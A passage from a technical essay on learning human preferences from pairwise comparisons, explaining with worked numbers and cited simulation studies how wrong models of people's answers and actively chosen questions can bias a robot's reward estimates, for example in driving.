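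These results concern actions that bring the person a reward, but the counting method also applies to repeated answers. Suppose a viewer with a β of 1 answers questions of equal difficulty. She guesses on the first ten while she works out what the clips show, then picks the better clip 90% of the time, which corresponds to a true gap of 2.2. After 20 questions she will have picked the better clip about 70% of the time, so the estimated gap is 0.85. After 200 questions the estimate is 2.0. The error from her early guesses shrinks with more questions, but much too slowly for a session of ten or twenty.

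*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reported that, in a simulated grid, a robot that assumed a learner's behaviour was fixed inferred the reward badly, especially from the early demonstrations, and improved as the behaviour settled. A robot that allowed for learning did well in most cases, even when it had the details of the learning process wrong. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that the right type of model matters more than its exact settings.

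### Do chosen questions make the harm worse?

When the robot designs its own questions rather than only observing, a wrong model of how people answer may lead it to concentrate on the questions whose answers mislead it most.

Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how this could happen. In this example, the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, but a program assumes it is a straight line. The two ends are the most informative places to measure a straight line, so an active program measures there and draws the line y = x. At the midpoint, where the true value is 0.25, this line predicts 0.5, while a line fitted to evenly spread measurements predicts 0.33. Over the whole range, the active program's average squared error is six times that of the line fitted to evenly spread measurements. If the truth were a straight line, measuring at the ends would be the better plan.

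The robot could also misjudge how much a driver values distance from another car. Suppose the first unit of distance is worth 1.4 to her and the second only 0.2. A question that compares no distance with two units has a reward gap of 1.6, so the robot learns a weight of 0.8 per unit. If the distance in ordinary traffic varies only between one and two units, her real weight there is 0.2, and the car would give up four times as much speed for extra distance as she wants. The 2017 method is more prone to this error because the robot builds its own questions, partly to show people situations that rarely occur on the road.

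In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles. Each gamble would either win or lose money, and declining it changed nothing. The program asked 100 questions from a set of 200, chosen either by information gain or at random, and then predicted the person's answers to all 200.

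When the simulated people followed the theory the programs assumed, the active and random programs both ended up with nearly the best possible predictions, and the active one got there sooner. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, which better describes how people really choose between gambles, the active program made systematically worse predictions than the random one. The active program's disadvantage generally grew with the mismatch between theory and behaviour, though the relationship was loose.

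Assuming more noise than there was reduced the harm. Sloman and colleagues examined why in a simpler line-fitting problem, where assuming ten times as much noise removed almost all the extra error. This held even when the program kept the questions it had chosen under the original assumption, so the benefit came from more cautious predictions rather than better questions. That benefit is another reason to guess low when β is uncertain, although assuming extra noise slows learning when the model is right.

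Active questions can keep their advantage over random ones when the model of the person is slightly wrong. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), simulated people made 30 comparisons, and the program modeled their preferences as a weighted sum of features. Active questions could still beat random ones if only a few pairs of features affected each other's value. If the people used a decision tree instead, active questions were at best marginally better and often no better or worse. If the program's list of features was incomplete, every method became less accurate and the differences between them shrank.

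*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the benchmark of simulated teachers that Lindner and El-Assady welcomed. One teacher answers perfectly, and another follows the logistic formula with a β of 1. A third makes random errors, giving the wrong answer 10% of the time however easy the question is. Others skip pairs in which both clips are poor, call close pairs equal, or discount the earlier parts of a clip, so that a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% of its value.

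The two learning programs they tested did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with those who skipped pairs or called them equal, but often did poorly with the teachers who made random errors. On a four-legged walking task, choosing the pairs whose answers the program predicted with the least certainty still worked better than choosing pairs at random, even though a teacher who could call pairs equal did so more often for the uncertain pairs. The program selected its pairs from stored clips and was allowed many more questions than a passenger would answer, up to 2,000 in the test that counted equal answers.

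*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a simulation study from September 2026, found that noise increased both the number of questions a robot needed and the relative advantage of actively chosen questions. The form of the reward function separately limited accuracy. Even with actively chosen questions, a weighted sum stopped improving before its error in predicting preferences fell to 10%, while a more flexible reward function kept improving.

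None of these experiments synthesized driving questions for a person with a systematic bias, so they don't measure how much harm the 2017 method would do in that case. As a precaution, Sloman and colleagues recommend adding some exploratory questions to those chosen for information. If the exploratory questions come from ordinary traffic, the robot can also use them to check whether it predicts the person's answers as accurately as its model of the person implies. Setting aside three of ten questions for this would leave seven chosen for information, and three answers could reveal only a very large mismatch.
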